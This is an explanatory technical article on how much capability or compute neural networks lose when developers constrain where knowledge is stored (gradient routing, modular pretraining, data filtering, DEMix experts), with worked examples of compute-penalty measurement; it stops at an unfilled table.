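# The alignment tax of imposed modular structure: does constraining where a neural network stores information make it fit data less well?

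## What is being constrained, and why it might cost anything

The alignment tax of imposed modular structure is the capability that a neural network loses, or the extra computing power it needs, because its developers restrict which of its parts may learn, store or pass on which information. Ordinary training has no such restrictions. Every adjustable number in the network can serve every purpose, and knowledge about viruses ends up in the same numbers as knowledge about cooking. Developers who want to find, switch off or delete the virus knowledge would rather have it in one known place. Researchers have to measure whether a network built that way will predict text less well than an ordinary one, but there are general reasons to expect that it will and some fairly good reasons to doubt it.

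### How ordinary training spreads knowledge

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its *parameters* are the numbers that determine its predictions. Its *loss* measures how bad those predictions are, so lower is better. This loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

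Training repeats one step a great many times. The training program takes a batch of text, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter rose slightly (the *gradient*), and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the parameters and $\eta$ the step size. The formula has no term for the subject of the text. If changing a parameter would improve the fit to a virology passage, the update changes it, even when that parameter also helps with recipes.

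Most current language models are *transformers*, stacks of layers with two main parts. *Attention* carries information between positions in the text, so that the model can connect a pronoun to a name ten words back. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands a list of numbers into a longer list of units, or neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result. Each part adds its output to a running list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Because the outputs are added together, a developer can place a small extra MLP beside the main one and later remove its contribution by setting it to zero (*ablation*).

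Without such constraints, training rarely stores one concept in one neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of distributed representations, in which many units jointly represent a concept, to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton. *Superposition* is a newer and more specific proposal that a network encodes features as overlapping directions when it must represent more features than it has dimensions. Barez and colleagues class this as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

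Knowledge is spread unevenly over the network. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons whose removal damages one fact in one task and leaves other facts intact. Because the sets are specific to the task as well as the fact, someone who deleted the neurons the model uses to complete "The capital city of France is" could easily miss others it uses when a question calls for the same fact in another form.

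### Why developers want knowledge in one place

Developers want *localisation*, which means that knowledge of one kind sits mainly in one known part of the network. The most pressing reason is to make that knowledge removable. A model that knows enough virology to help a vaccine researcher may also help someone build a weapon, and suppressing such knowledge after training tends not to last. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on a few examples can quickly restore knowledge that "unlearning" methods had removed.

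The usual comparison is with *data filtering*, which means training the model without the unwanted texts. Those texts are called the *forget set*, and everything the model should still handle well is the *retain set*. A filtered model was not trained on the forget set, so an attacker has little to recover. Filtering also appears to sacrifice little capability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering substantially reduced proxy measures of knowledge about biological threats, with no apparent net loss of abilities outside biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. The same paper calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because its classifier identifies tokens that concern a subject, which are not quite the same as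 tokens that teach a dangerous skill.

Filtering works well, but it has two drawbacks that motivate modules. First, it needs labels, and Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that comprehensive labels for harmful material are hard to obtain. The model trains on whatever the labels miss. Second, a filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to offer virology to hospitals, hacking knowledge to security firms and neither to the public must train a separate model for each group, which Roland and colleagues consider unaffordable for the largest models. With a localised module, one training run can yield a model with the dual-use capability for trusted users and another without it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) names this as an advantage over filtering.

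The remaining motive for constraining where a network stores information is to make the network easier to inspect. Barez and colleagues write that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Reverse-engineering a finished network is slow. Cloud and colleagues argue that complete understanding may be unnecessary, because controlling the mechanisms behind a few safety-critical properties, such as hazardous information or the capacity for deception, might be enough to support significant guarantees.

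Capabilities are *entangled* when they rely on the same knowledge, so that removing one damages the other. This is a problem for every method of removal. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biology, which includes much of what a person would need to know to build a biological weapon. A narrow filter may leave enough general biology for the model to work out the rest, and a filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless at biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that some of this damage may be unavoidable, and claim only that their method could offer a better trade-off. The damage comes from the choice of what to remove, and filtering causes it too, so it should not be counted as part of the alignment tax of modular structure.

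### The tax

An *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses, or the extra compute it needs, because developers make it safer or easier to understand. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for the drop in benchmark scores after safety fine-tuning. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

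Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the term in that narrower sense when their fine-tuned model, InstructGPT, got worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests. They recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the fine-tuning. The losses reported in this literature are often small, and sometimes performance improves instead. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an average drop of 2 to 4 percentage points from its own method. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made small models perform worse on a coding evaluation but improved the performance of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

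With modular structure, the tax usually comes earlier, as a higher loss in pretraining. Researchers can convert that loss into a *compute ratio*, the share of ordinary training compute that an unconstrained model would need to reach the same loss. The blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch to a less aligned rival.

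### Three kinds of constraint

A developer can restrict which parameters each piece of training data can update. *Gradient routing*, a method from Cloud and colleagues, does this with masks. For example, when the network trains on a virology passage, the mask can block updates to all parameters outside a region reserved for virology.

Another option is to restrict which connections exist. If most weights stay at exactly zero, each unit takes input from only a few others, and a person might be able to trace the paths. Barez and colleagues count this weight-sparse training among the methods that aim at interpretability by design.

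In the third approach, the developer builds in a layer of named concepts that every prediction must pass through. The network's answer depends on the values of those concepts, which a person can read and alter.

Some of these constraints shrink the set of functions that the network can compute. Removing connections rules out any function that needs them. A concept layer also shrinks the set, unless the developer adds a side channel for whatever the concepts leave out. Under gradient routing, as Cloud and colleagues define it, the network can still compute every function that an ordinary network of the same shape can. This is because the masks act only in the backward pass, where the training program computes gradients, and leave the forward pass, where the network computes its predictions, unchanged. If a routed network fits the data less well before ablation, the cause must therefore lie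 in optimisation, since the masks change the path that training takes and the place where it stops. Some later designs also switch modules on and off in the forward pass, which complicates this argument. Ablation shrinks the set of functions because it fixes a block of parameters at zero.

### The case for a cost

In their March 2025 research agenda, which builds on gradient routing, even advocates of selective modularity concede that the kinds of structure that bring real safety benefits may be "prohibitively costly", as measured by how well a model fits its training data.

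The simplest argument is a matter of logic. Let $\Theta$ be the set of all parameter settings and $S$ the smaller set that a constraint permits. Every member of $S$ is also a member of $\Theta$, so

$$\min_{\theta \in S} L(\theta) \;\ge\; \min_{\theta \in \Theta} L(\theta).$$

The best constrained network can at most match the best unconstrained one, so no training method will let the best sparse network beat the best dense network of the same size on the same data. The inequality doesn't tell us how large the gap is, and it may be zero. It also compares the best possible settings, which nobody expects training to find in a large network. And it applies only to the training data, so a constraint that keeps a network from fitting the accidents of its sample can still lower the loss on new text. The argument gives no reason to expect gradient routing to raise the loss before ablation, because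 there $S$ and $\Theta$ are the same set.

The loss of shared learning seems to me more serious in practice than anything in that inequality.

Grammar, common vocabulary and the habits of scientific prose are useful in every domain, so a parameter that learns them from one text also helps with others. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) quotes an early statement of this point by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who valued distributed representations because "they automatically give rise to generalizations". Strictly separate modules lose this benefit. Roland and colleagues write that when each domain has its own module and there is no shared core, each module has to learn basic language structure again from its own limited data.

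Blocked gradients also distort training. Suppose the total loss is $L_1 + L_2$, with $L_1$ for general text and $L_2$ for virology, and suppose a mask stops virology from updating the shared parameters $A$. Training comes to rest where

$$\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial A} = 0, \quad \text{whereas a minimum of the total loss requires} \quad \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial A} = 0.$$

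The shared parameters settle at values that suit general text and never adjust to supply what the virology module could use. Better values exist, but the updates do not lead to them. How much the mask distorts training depends on where it is applied. A mask on a layer's output also keeps earlier layers from receiving information about how they affect the prediction through that layer. A mask on the updates of particular parameters leaves all other gradients intact, and the March 2025 agenda reports that this milder version harms performance less.

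Deleting a module can also raise the loss, because the rest of the network was trained with the module's output present and ablation gives every later layer inputs of a kind it has rarely seen. In an ordinary network, removing one piece of information can affect unrelated knowledge, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) warns. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains this through superposition: when two entities share directions in the network's internal representations, an update aimed at one also shifts the other. Modules should reduce this damage, but only to the extent that the rest of the network has learned to work without them. One remedy is to switch the module off occasionally during pretraining and train the remaining network on the retain set. This reduces the jump in loss at deletion, but with poor labels it can also teach the remaining network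 the material the developer wanted to keep out of it.

### The case against

Reordering the hidden neurons of an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function it computes. An MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons therefore has 1,000 factorial orderings with identical loss, so requiring the virology neurons to occupy positions 1 to 80 doesn't in itself raise the loss. It does so only if good networks need neurons that do virology and other work at once. Large networks probably also have many solutions of nearly equal loss that are not reorderings of each other, and some of these may be more modular than the one ordinary training finds. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* provides mild evidence for this, because it reports fact-specific neurons in models that nobody had trained to have them.

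If a network has more parameters than it needs for its data, reserving a few of them for one subject also takes little from the rest. But how much spare capacity networks have is open to dispute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that neurons which respond to several unrelated concepts may reflect "an efficient coding strategy under dimension pressure", with rare features as the natural candidates for packing together. Dangerous knowledge is mostly rare in training data, so on this account an ordinary network would store it in shared space, and a private region for it uses capacity that could have held something else. A developer can avoid this loss of capacity by adding the module to a full-sized network, but that requires extra parameters.

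Separation may even help, because when two tasks pull a shared parameter in opposite directions, each undoes some of the other's progress. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a remedy for this in safety fine-tuning. The method uses gradients on small reference datasets to estimate which directions in parameter space matter for general capability, then removes the part of each safety update that lies along those directions. With two successive stages of fine-tuning, it raised the average gain across the paper's safety and capability tests from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Restricting what some data may change can therefore improve the result. However, fine-tuning is a favourable case because later stages can overwrite earlier ones, whereas pretraining mixes all its data throughout and has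 more chance to find a compromise.

*Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) contains a formula with both sides of the argument in it. The paper concerns diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, but the algebra is general. It compares an update in which tasks use partly separate parameters with one in which they share everything, and asks how much better the combined update serves a given task $a$:

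$$\text{change} = \sum_{b \ne a} w_b (1 - o_{ab}) \big( [-c_{ab}]_+ - [c_{ab}]_+ \big) \; - \; w_a (1 - o_{aa}) \, \lVert v_a \rVert^2$$

Here $w_b$ is the weight of task $b$, $o_{ab}$ is the overlap between the parts that the two tasks use, and $c_{ab}$ is the inner product of their gradients, which is positive when the tasks require similar changes. The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Separation removes both the interference between tasks, given by the first bracketed term, and the help they give each other, given by the second. The last term, in which $v_a$ is the task's own gradient, accounts for how a task's correction weakens when it is spread over several modules, and is zero if each task uses exactly one. The formula describes a single step in a simplified local model, so it cannot predict the outcome of a training run, but it does show that the dispute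 depends on whether the gradients of different domains mostly agree.

### A worked example with two averages

A small statistical problem shows how agreement between tasks and the amount of data interact. Suppose two tasks each involve estimating an unknown mean from measurements with noise variance 1. The large task has 990 measurements and the small one has 10. The true means differ by $d$.

If the analyst isolates the small task and averages its ten measurements, the expected squared error is $1/10 = 0.1$. If the analyst pools all 1,000 measurements and uses their average for both tasks, the variance falls to $1/1000 = 0.001$. But the pooled average sits 99% of the way towards the large task's mean, which gives the small task a bias of $0.99d$. Its expected squared error is then

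$$(0.99d)^2 + 0.001 \approx 0.98d^2 + 0.001.$$

Separation wins only when this exceeds 0.1, which happens once $d$ is larger than about 0.32.

The analyst can also estimate the small task's mean as a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the average of the 990 and $1 - w$ on the average of the ten. The best weight is $w = 0.1/(d^2 + 0.101)$, which gives the following expected squared error for the small task.

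| True difference $d$ | Isolated | Pooled | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.32 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.981 | 0.091 |

When the two means are equal, isolation makes the small task's error a hundred times larger. The large task loses only ten measurements, so its error rises by about 1%, from 0.00100 to 0.00101. Isolation increases error most when the domains agree and the isolated one has little data, and nearly all of the increase is in the isolated domain.

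The blend matters because the borrowing can go in one direction. The small task can draw on the 990 measurements while the large task's estimate leaves out the ten, so deleting the ten later would not change the large task's estimate. A network with a shared core and a small added module can work in roughly this way, although its designers do not know $d$ and cannot calculate the best weight. The value of $d$ also varies within a domain. Virology papers share their grammar with the rest of written English, so $d$ is near zero for that part of the task, but the names of viral proteins have almost no counterpart in general text. If a module has to learn both the grammar and the proteins from virology papers alone, most of the resulting loss in fit will come from the grammar.

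## How to measure the cost fairly

Suppose an ordinary network reaches a loss of 3.000 on general text, and a network with imposed modules reaches 3.015. Whether this small difference is negligible depends on how much training the ordinary network needed to get from 3.015 to 3.000.

Reducing loss by a given amount takes more data and compute as a model gets better. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that going from a loss of 10 to 9, which is close to random guessing, takes far less of both than going from 3 to 2. The amount needed also varies with the kind of text, so a gap of 0.015 on virology papers can represent quite a different amount of lost training from the same gap on recipes. For these reasons, both Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues convert losses into training compute before comparing models, though in different ways.

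### Two conversions from loss to compute

The first conversion uses several ordinary models of different sizes. Shilov and colleagues trained four on unfiltered Wikipedia text, with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for dividing compute between model size and data. They estimated each model's compute $C$ as six operations per parameter per token, then fitted a curve to the four final losses, separately for each kind of test text:

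$$\ell = a\,C^{-b}$$

The exponent $b$ determines how quickly the loss $\ell$ falls as compute grows. Solving for $C$ gives the compute at which an ordinary model would reach the constrained model's loss $\ell_m$. If the baseline used compute $C_0$ and its loss $\ell_0$ lies on the curve, then

$$C_{\text{eq}} = \left(\frac{a}{\ell_m}\right)^{1/b}, \qquad \text{compute penalty} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{eq}}}{C_0} = 1 - \left(\frac{\ell_0}{\ell_m}\right)^{1/b}.$$

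Because $b$ is small, the exponent $1/b$ is large, so a small difference in loss becomes a much larger difference in effective compute. A loss of 3.015 is 0.5% above 3.000. If $b = 0.05$, the compute ratio is $1.005^{-20} \approx 0.905$, so the constrained model has lost about 9.5% of its effective compute. If $b = 0.1$, the ratio is $1.005^{-10} \approx 0.951$ and the penalty is about 5%. The table gives more illustrative values. Its middle column uses the exponent that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) fitted to ordinary models that predict one token after another.

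| Loss above baseline | Penalty if $b = 0.05$ | Penalty if $b = 0.06$ | Penalty if $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 33% | 28% | 18% |

The second conversion needs a baseline of only one size. Roland and colleagues measured the baseline's loss on each dataset about 100 times in the course of its training. To these points they fitted a learning curve that gives the loss after $s$ training steps, with three constants $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$, and then inverted it:

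$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}, \qquad L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0.$$

The inverse turns any loss into a number of baseline steps. Since the baseline's size is fixed, steps are proportional to compute, and the compute ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_m)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)}.$$

A ratio of 0.9 means that the constrained model ended with a loss the baseline had reached after 90% of its training. Roland and colleagues calculate the denominator by passing the baseline's final loss through the fitted curve, rather than using the number of steps the baseline actually took, so that an error in the fit affects both the numerator and the denominator and largely cancels. They also leave out a floor, a constant for the loss that no amount of training removes. With a floor, a constrained model that beat the baseline by enough might have no equivalent number of steps.

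A researcher can also skip the formula and draw straight lines between the baseline models on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* does this, and reports that its largest filtered model learned medicine as if its compute had been cut 7,000-fold. The paper's models span only about a 100-fold range of compute, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to require extending the line well below the smallest model. I would read it as a very large reduction and not rely much on the exact number.

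### Why the conversions need not agree

The two methods spend compute differently. Shilov and colleagues vary model size and data together, while Roland and colleagues hold the size fixed and vary only how long the model trains. A standard formula for loss, with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, shows what follows:

$$L(P, D) = E + \frac{U}{P^{u}} + \frac{V}{D^{v}}$$

Here $E$ is the floor, and $U$, $V$, $u$ and $v$ are constants. If the developer divides the baseline's compute ideally between size and data, a little more compute gives the same improvement whether it goes to size or data, so the conversions give nearly the same result for small gaps. They differ for large gaps, because training a large model and stopping early takes more compute to reach a poor loss than training a smaller model would.

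With $u = v = 0.3$, for example, a constraint that raises the part of the loss above the floor by 10% has a penalty of 47% under the first method and 46% under the second. If the constraint doubles that part, the first method gives a 102-fold reduction in compute and the second a 39-fold reduction. Under these idealised assumptions, the choice of method hardly affects the tax on retained text, but it can change the apparent strength of removal by a factor of two or three.

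Studies also disagree about how to handle learning-rate schedules. Developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had this drop, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose training was planned to end there. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) criticises the widely used cosine schedule for this reason, since one run can't show the losses that runs of other lengths would reach. Roland and colleagues kept the step size constant for most of training and reduced it over the last tenth, so most of their curve describes a model before the drop. Madsen and colleagues first estimated the decayed losses with a method that took less compute. When the results were inconsistent, they gave each checkpoint its own final decay.

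### Which baseline, and what to hold equal

The choice between an unfiltered and a filtered baseline depends on what the developer would otherwise have built. An unfiltered baseline shows how much general capability the developer gives up by making knowledge removable, while a filtered one shows how much they give up by using modules instead of the usual method of filtering that knowledge out. A filtered model can be better at general text than an unfiltered one, because a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train on more general text in place of what was filtered out. On general knowledge, Shilov and colleagues found compute penalties relative to an unfiltered model of −10% and −15% for their two filtered models, and 5% for a model trained with their own method. That model is therefore 14% or 17% behind if a filtered model is the baseline (1 − 0.95/1.10 and 1 − 0.95/1.15).

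That result did not hold when Roland and colleagues tested filtering on children's stories. The filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.96 on the remaining topics, slightly below the unfiltered baseline. One plausible reason is that stories on the excluded topics also help a model learn to write the others.

A network with extra modules stores more parameters than an ordinary one, and may use more of them on each token. The parameters it uses on a given token are its *active parameters*. In the stories test, each layer of the baseline had 2,048 hidden MLP units. The modular network had a core of 1,856 and four modules of 192, with at most one module active at a time, so it also used at most 2,048. But it stored 2,624, 28% more than the baseline. If Roland and colleagues had matched stored parameters instead, they would have needed a smaller core or smaller modules, and the modular network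 would probably have fit the data worse.

In their larger experiments they kept the core at full size, which left the modular network with more active parameters than the baseline. They compensated by shortening its training. Let $P_{\text{base}}$, $P_{\text{core}}$ and $P_{\text{aux}}$ be the parameters of the baseline, the core network and one module. Let $L_{\text{base}}$ be the number of tokens in baseline training, $L_{\text{core}}$ the number that the modular network processes with the core alone, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ the number it processes with a module active. If compute is proportional to tokens times active parameters, the adjustment is

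$$\lambda = \frac{L_{\text{base}}\,P_{\text{base}}}{L_{\text{core}}\,P_{\text{core}} + L_{\text{aux}}\,(P_{\text{core}} + P_{\text{aux}})},$$

and the modular network trains on $\lambda L_{\text{core}}$ and $\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$ tokens. Multiplying both by the same factor preserves the mixture of data. As an illustration, suppose the baseline and the core each have 800 million parameters, and a module of 50 million is active on a fifth of the tokens. Then $\lambda = 1/(1 + 0.2 \times 0.0625) \approx 0.988$, so the modular network trains on about 1.2% fewer tokens. If the active part of a modular network is smaller than the baseline, $\lambda$ exceeds 1 and the network trains for longer.

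Comparing modular and unconstrained networks at equal compute seems the fairest default, since compute is what the developer pays for. But this ignores the memory that the extra modules occupy. When good data is scarce but compute is plentiful, it would be better to compare them at equal data.

### Before or after ablation, and on which text

A network with removable modules can be run as several models, and each needs its own baseline. The full version should be compared with a model trained on unfiltered data, and the ablated version with one trained on filtered data. A small performance loss in one version doesn't guarantee a small loss in the other. In two of the settings that Roland and colleagues tried, the loss could look small or large depending on which version was measured. In one, the core was never trained with an unnecessary module active, and its compute ratio on general stories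 was 0.98 with all modules ablated but 0.87 with one switched on. At the opposite extreme, a random module was active for every general batch, so the core came to depend on the modules and its ratio after ablation fell to 0.79.

The choice of test text matters just as much. General text gives the cleanest measure of the tax, because results on text from neighbouring fields also reflect entangled capabilities. When Shilov and colleagues filtered only biology articles out of the training data, the model still had a 7% compute penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science. A fair measure of the modules' tax in those fields would subtract the increase in loss that filtering alone causes. High loss on the target text counts towards the tax only while the module is on, since it is the intended result when the module is off.

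Formatting can distort these comparisons. A model that has never seen a scientific paper will do badly on virology papers partly because of their citations and section headings. Roland and colleagues therefore put general scientific papers in the core data and processed them the same way as the virology papers, so that the remaining difference would mostly reflect virology.

### Tuning and seeds

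Unequal tuning has misled researchers who compare optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. Papers on new optimisers often reported training 1.4 to 2 times faster than with the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) compared ten optimisers after tuning each carefully, and found smaller speedups, which fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A poorly tuned baseline makes the alternative look better, so tuning a modular network more carefully than the unconstrained network it is compared with would hide a tax.

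Small models are the most prone to this problem, and most experiments on modular structure use them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. With only 4 configurations per model size, they saw no regular relation between loss and scale. With 64 the relation was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

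Few studies of modules come near that standard. Roland and colleagues tuned the step size and batch size on baseline models, using 12 combinations at each of four sizes, and applied the results to the modular network too, reasoning that the two cores are similar. This gives the baseline an advantage, although the modular network has extra settings that they could adjust to improve its results. Shilov and colleagues used one learning rate for all four of their baseline sizes. If that rate suited the larger models better, the smaller ones would have ended with needlessly high losses, making the fitted $b$ too large and the penalties too small. Implementation details can matter even more than tuning, as Roland and colleagues found with the way their code accumulated gradients.

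Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a gap is due to chance. Converting loss to compute also magnifies chance differences, so with $b = 0.05$, a random difference of 0.1% in loss becomes a 2% difference in compute. In the stories test, the modular network scored $0.938 \pm 0.029$ on the core topics and filtering scored $0.961 \pm 0.015$ (90% confidence intervals from three seeds). The intervals overlap heavily, so the test does not establish that the modular network performs worse than filtering on those topics. These intervals also omit uncertainty about the baseline. At 2 and 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues were able to run each method only once.

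### Removal against retained performance

A single pair of numbers, one for removal and one for what remains, can be badly misleading. The stories test included DEMix, an earlier design with a separate expert module for each domain. Its compute ratio on the topics it was supposed to lack was 0.26, against 0.78 for filtering, so on removal alone it looks much better. But its ratio on the core topics was only 0.25, so it did poorly on all topics rather than selectively forgetting some.

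A trade-off curve makes such failures visible. The researcher plots loss on the forget set against loss on the retain set for many versions of each method, and compares methods at equal retained performance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* varies the filter's strictness, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trains a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Shilov and colleagues plot successive checkpoints of each training run, which takes much less compute but compares finished models with unfinished ones. If one method has a higher forget-set loss at every level of retained performance, its advantage doesn't depend on how its designers balanced forgetting against retention.

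For methods that alter a finished model, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) proposes equalising retained performance first. It blends the original parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ with the altered ones $\theta$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta$$

The researcher picks the largest $\alpha$ that still preserves a chosen share of the original score on other data, then compares how much each method has removed. This probably would not work for networks trained separately from scratch, because averaging two unrelated networks seldom produces a useful one. For that case, Shilov and colleagues took two filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss was about as high as the finished modular model's. They then tried to teach all of them biology again. The modular model took about as long to relearn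 it as the weaker of the two filtered models, so its general weakness alone could not explain its resistance to relearning.

Removing a module can also push the probabilities of some words below what random guessing would give, and a few such words greatly raise the average loss after ablation. An attacker could undo this with a trivial correction, so Shilov and colleagues train one small adjustment per vocabulary item before measuring the loss. This lowers the forget loss wherever such a correction is enough.

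Even a good trade-off curve doesn't show how much compute a method wastes. Two methods can trace the same curve while one needs far more compute to reach the same point. In the biology experiment, the original form of gradient routing finished near a filtered model's curve, at roughly the point the filtered model had reached after 20% of its training. Gradient routing therefore used about five times as much compute to get there.

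### Does the cost grow with scale?

A 5% penalty in a small model would be tolerable at any size if it stayed at 5%. To find out, researchers can run *fixed-compute sweeps*. They choose a compute budget and train several model sizes on it, giving smaller models more tokens and larger ones fewer. Models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large see too little data, so the best loss lies in between. Madsen and colleagues fit a parabola to the results at each budget,

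$$\ell = k\,(\log P - \log P^*)^2 + \ell^*,$$

where $k$ sets its curvature, $P^*$ is the best size and $\ell^*$ the loss at that size. They repeat this at four budgets, with and without the constraint. The method lets each design use the size that suits it best, which matters if the constraint changes the ideal size. The operations that the added structure performs have to count towards the budget.

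Suppose the best losses follow $a_0 C^{-b_0}$ for ordinary networks and $a_1 C^{-b_1}$ for constrained ones. The compute ratio is then

$$r(C) = \left(\frac{a_0}{a_1}\right)^{1/b_0} C^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}.$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the tax is a constant fraction of compute. If $b_1$ is smaller, the tax grows without limit as compute increases. Even with $b_0 = 0.05$ and $b_1 = 0.049$, a 5% tax becomes 17% after a thousandfold increase in compute. The 90% intervals that Madsen and colleagues report for ordinary next-token models extend 0.002 in each direction, so sweeps this precise can rule out a steeply growing tax but not a slowly growing one.

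A fixed gap in loss corresponds to a larger share of compute as the loss falls. With $b = 0.05$, a gap of 0.02 is equivalent to wasting 9.5% of the compute when the loss is 4, and 15% when it is 2.5.

An added structure of fixed size can also make the tax appear to shrink as networks grow. The concept layer that Madsen and colleagues tested made up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest networks and 4% in those with 8 billion parameters, so it hurt the small networks most.

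Extrapolating from sweeps is riskier still. For their 8-billion-parameter model, a fit with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61, and a plain power law predicted about 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72, higher than both predictions. Lourie and colleagues had the same problem when they compared two ways of arranging a transformer's normalisation layers. If they let each design have its own floor, the design that did worse in their experiments appeared to become the better one at larger scales. If they assumed a common floor, it stayed worse at every scale. They advise trusting the comparison near the sizes that researchers have trained.

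### Whether loss predicts performance on tasks

Researchers use cross-entropy loss as a stand-in for capability because small models often score near chance on benchmarks, where a real drop in ability would not show. This works fairly well when the models have the same training data. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier evidence that, under this condition, models with equal loss have similar capabilities, even across different architectures. Their own two designs fell on a common trend when they plotted accuracy on several simple tasks against loss.

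Networks with sparse connections or concept layers can meet this condition, because the developer can train them and the ordinary network on identical text. A baseline trained on filtered data does not meet it. A network with an ablated module is harder to classify, because it trained on all the data but is supposed to behave as if it had not seen some of it. Equal loss on general text is therefore weaker evidence of equal ability in comparisons that involve filtering or ablation, which are the ones that matter most for removal.

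Predicting how task scores change with scale is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that a simple linear relation fitted closely in only 39% of the cases they examined. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that different training recipes did best on validation loss and on task scores at 1 billion parameters, and it uses both measures to choose between recipes. Ideally, a study of modules would also use both. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* checks its losses against task scores. Its 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. Roland and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues rely on loss, and both groups acknowledge that it may be an incomplete measure.

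### One run in place of several

The comparisons so far are between single models, but a developer who wants several versions has to compare whole sets of models. Roland and colleagues consider five versions: a core model with no dual-use knowledge, and four that each add one dual-use field. Filtering takes five full training runs, while the modular network takes one. If the modular network's compute ratio is 0.95, the developer could make up the shortfall with roughly 5% more compute and still use only about a fifth as much as filtering. Even at a ratio of 0.5, the modular network would need about two runs' worth of compute, compared with five for filtering. Four modules also allow 16 combinations, so the developer could save more compute if customers want several fields at once.

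However, the factor of five depends on what the modular network is compared with. A developer can also train one core model and then fine-tune a small add-on for each field. Roland and colleagues did this with the same total compute as their modular network. They got similar results when they used one add-on at a time, but combining several worked less well. A developer who wants only a public model without virology needs just one filtered run, so modules save no training compute in that case.

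## Separate expert modules for separate kinds of data

The most direct way to impose modular structure is to give each kind of data its own part of the network and send every text to the part that matches its label. *Mixture-of-experts* models suit this approach because each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Usually a small learned component, the *router*, picks the experts. If the developer assigns them by subject instead, deleting the virology expert should remove the model's knowledge of virology.

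### DEMix and its first results

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) built language models on this plan. The training text came from eight sources, including medical papers, US court opinions, product reviews and Reddit comments, and each source was treated as a domain. Every layer had eight experts, each as large as the MLP of an ordinary model. During training, every token in a document passed only through the expert for its source. All domains shared the attention layers and embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers).

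A DEMix model runs only one expert at a time, so it needs the same compute per update as an ordinary "dense" model. Gururangan and colleagues trained both kinds for about 48 hours on the same number of processors. They reported *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The table gives average perplexities over the eight domains for models trained on equal amounts of text from each.

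| Active parameters | Dense | Dense, given a domain label | DEMix, one expert | DEMix, experts mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
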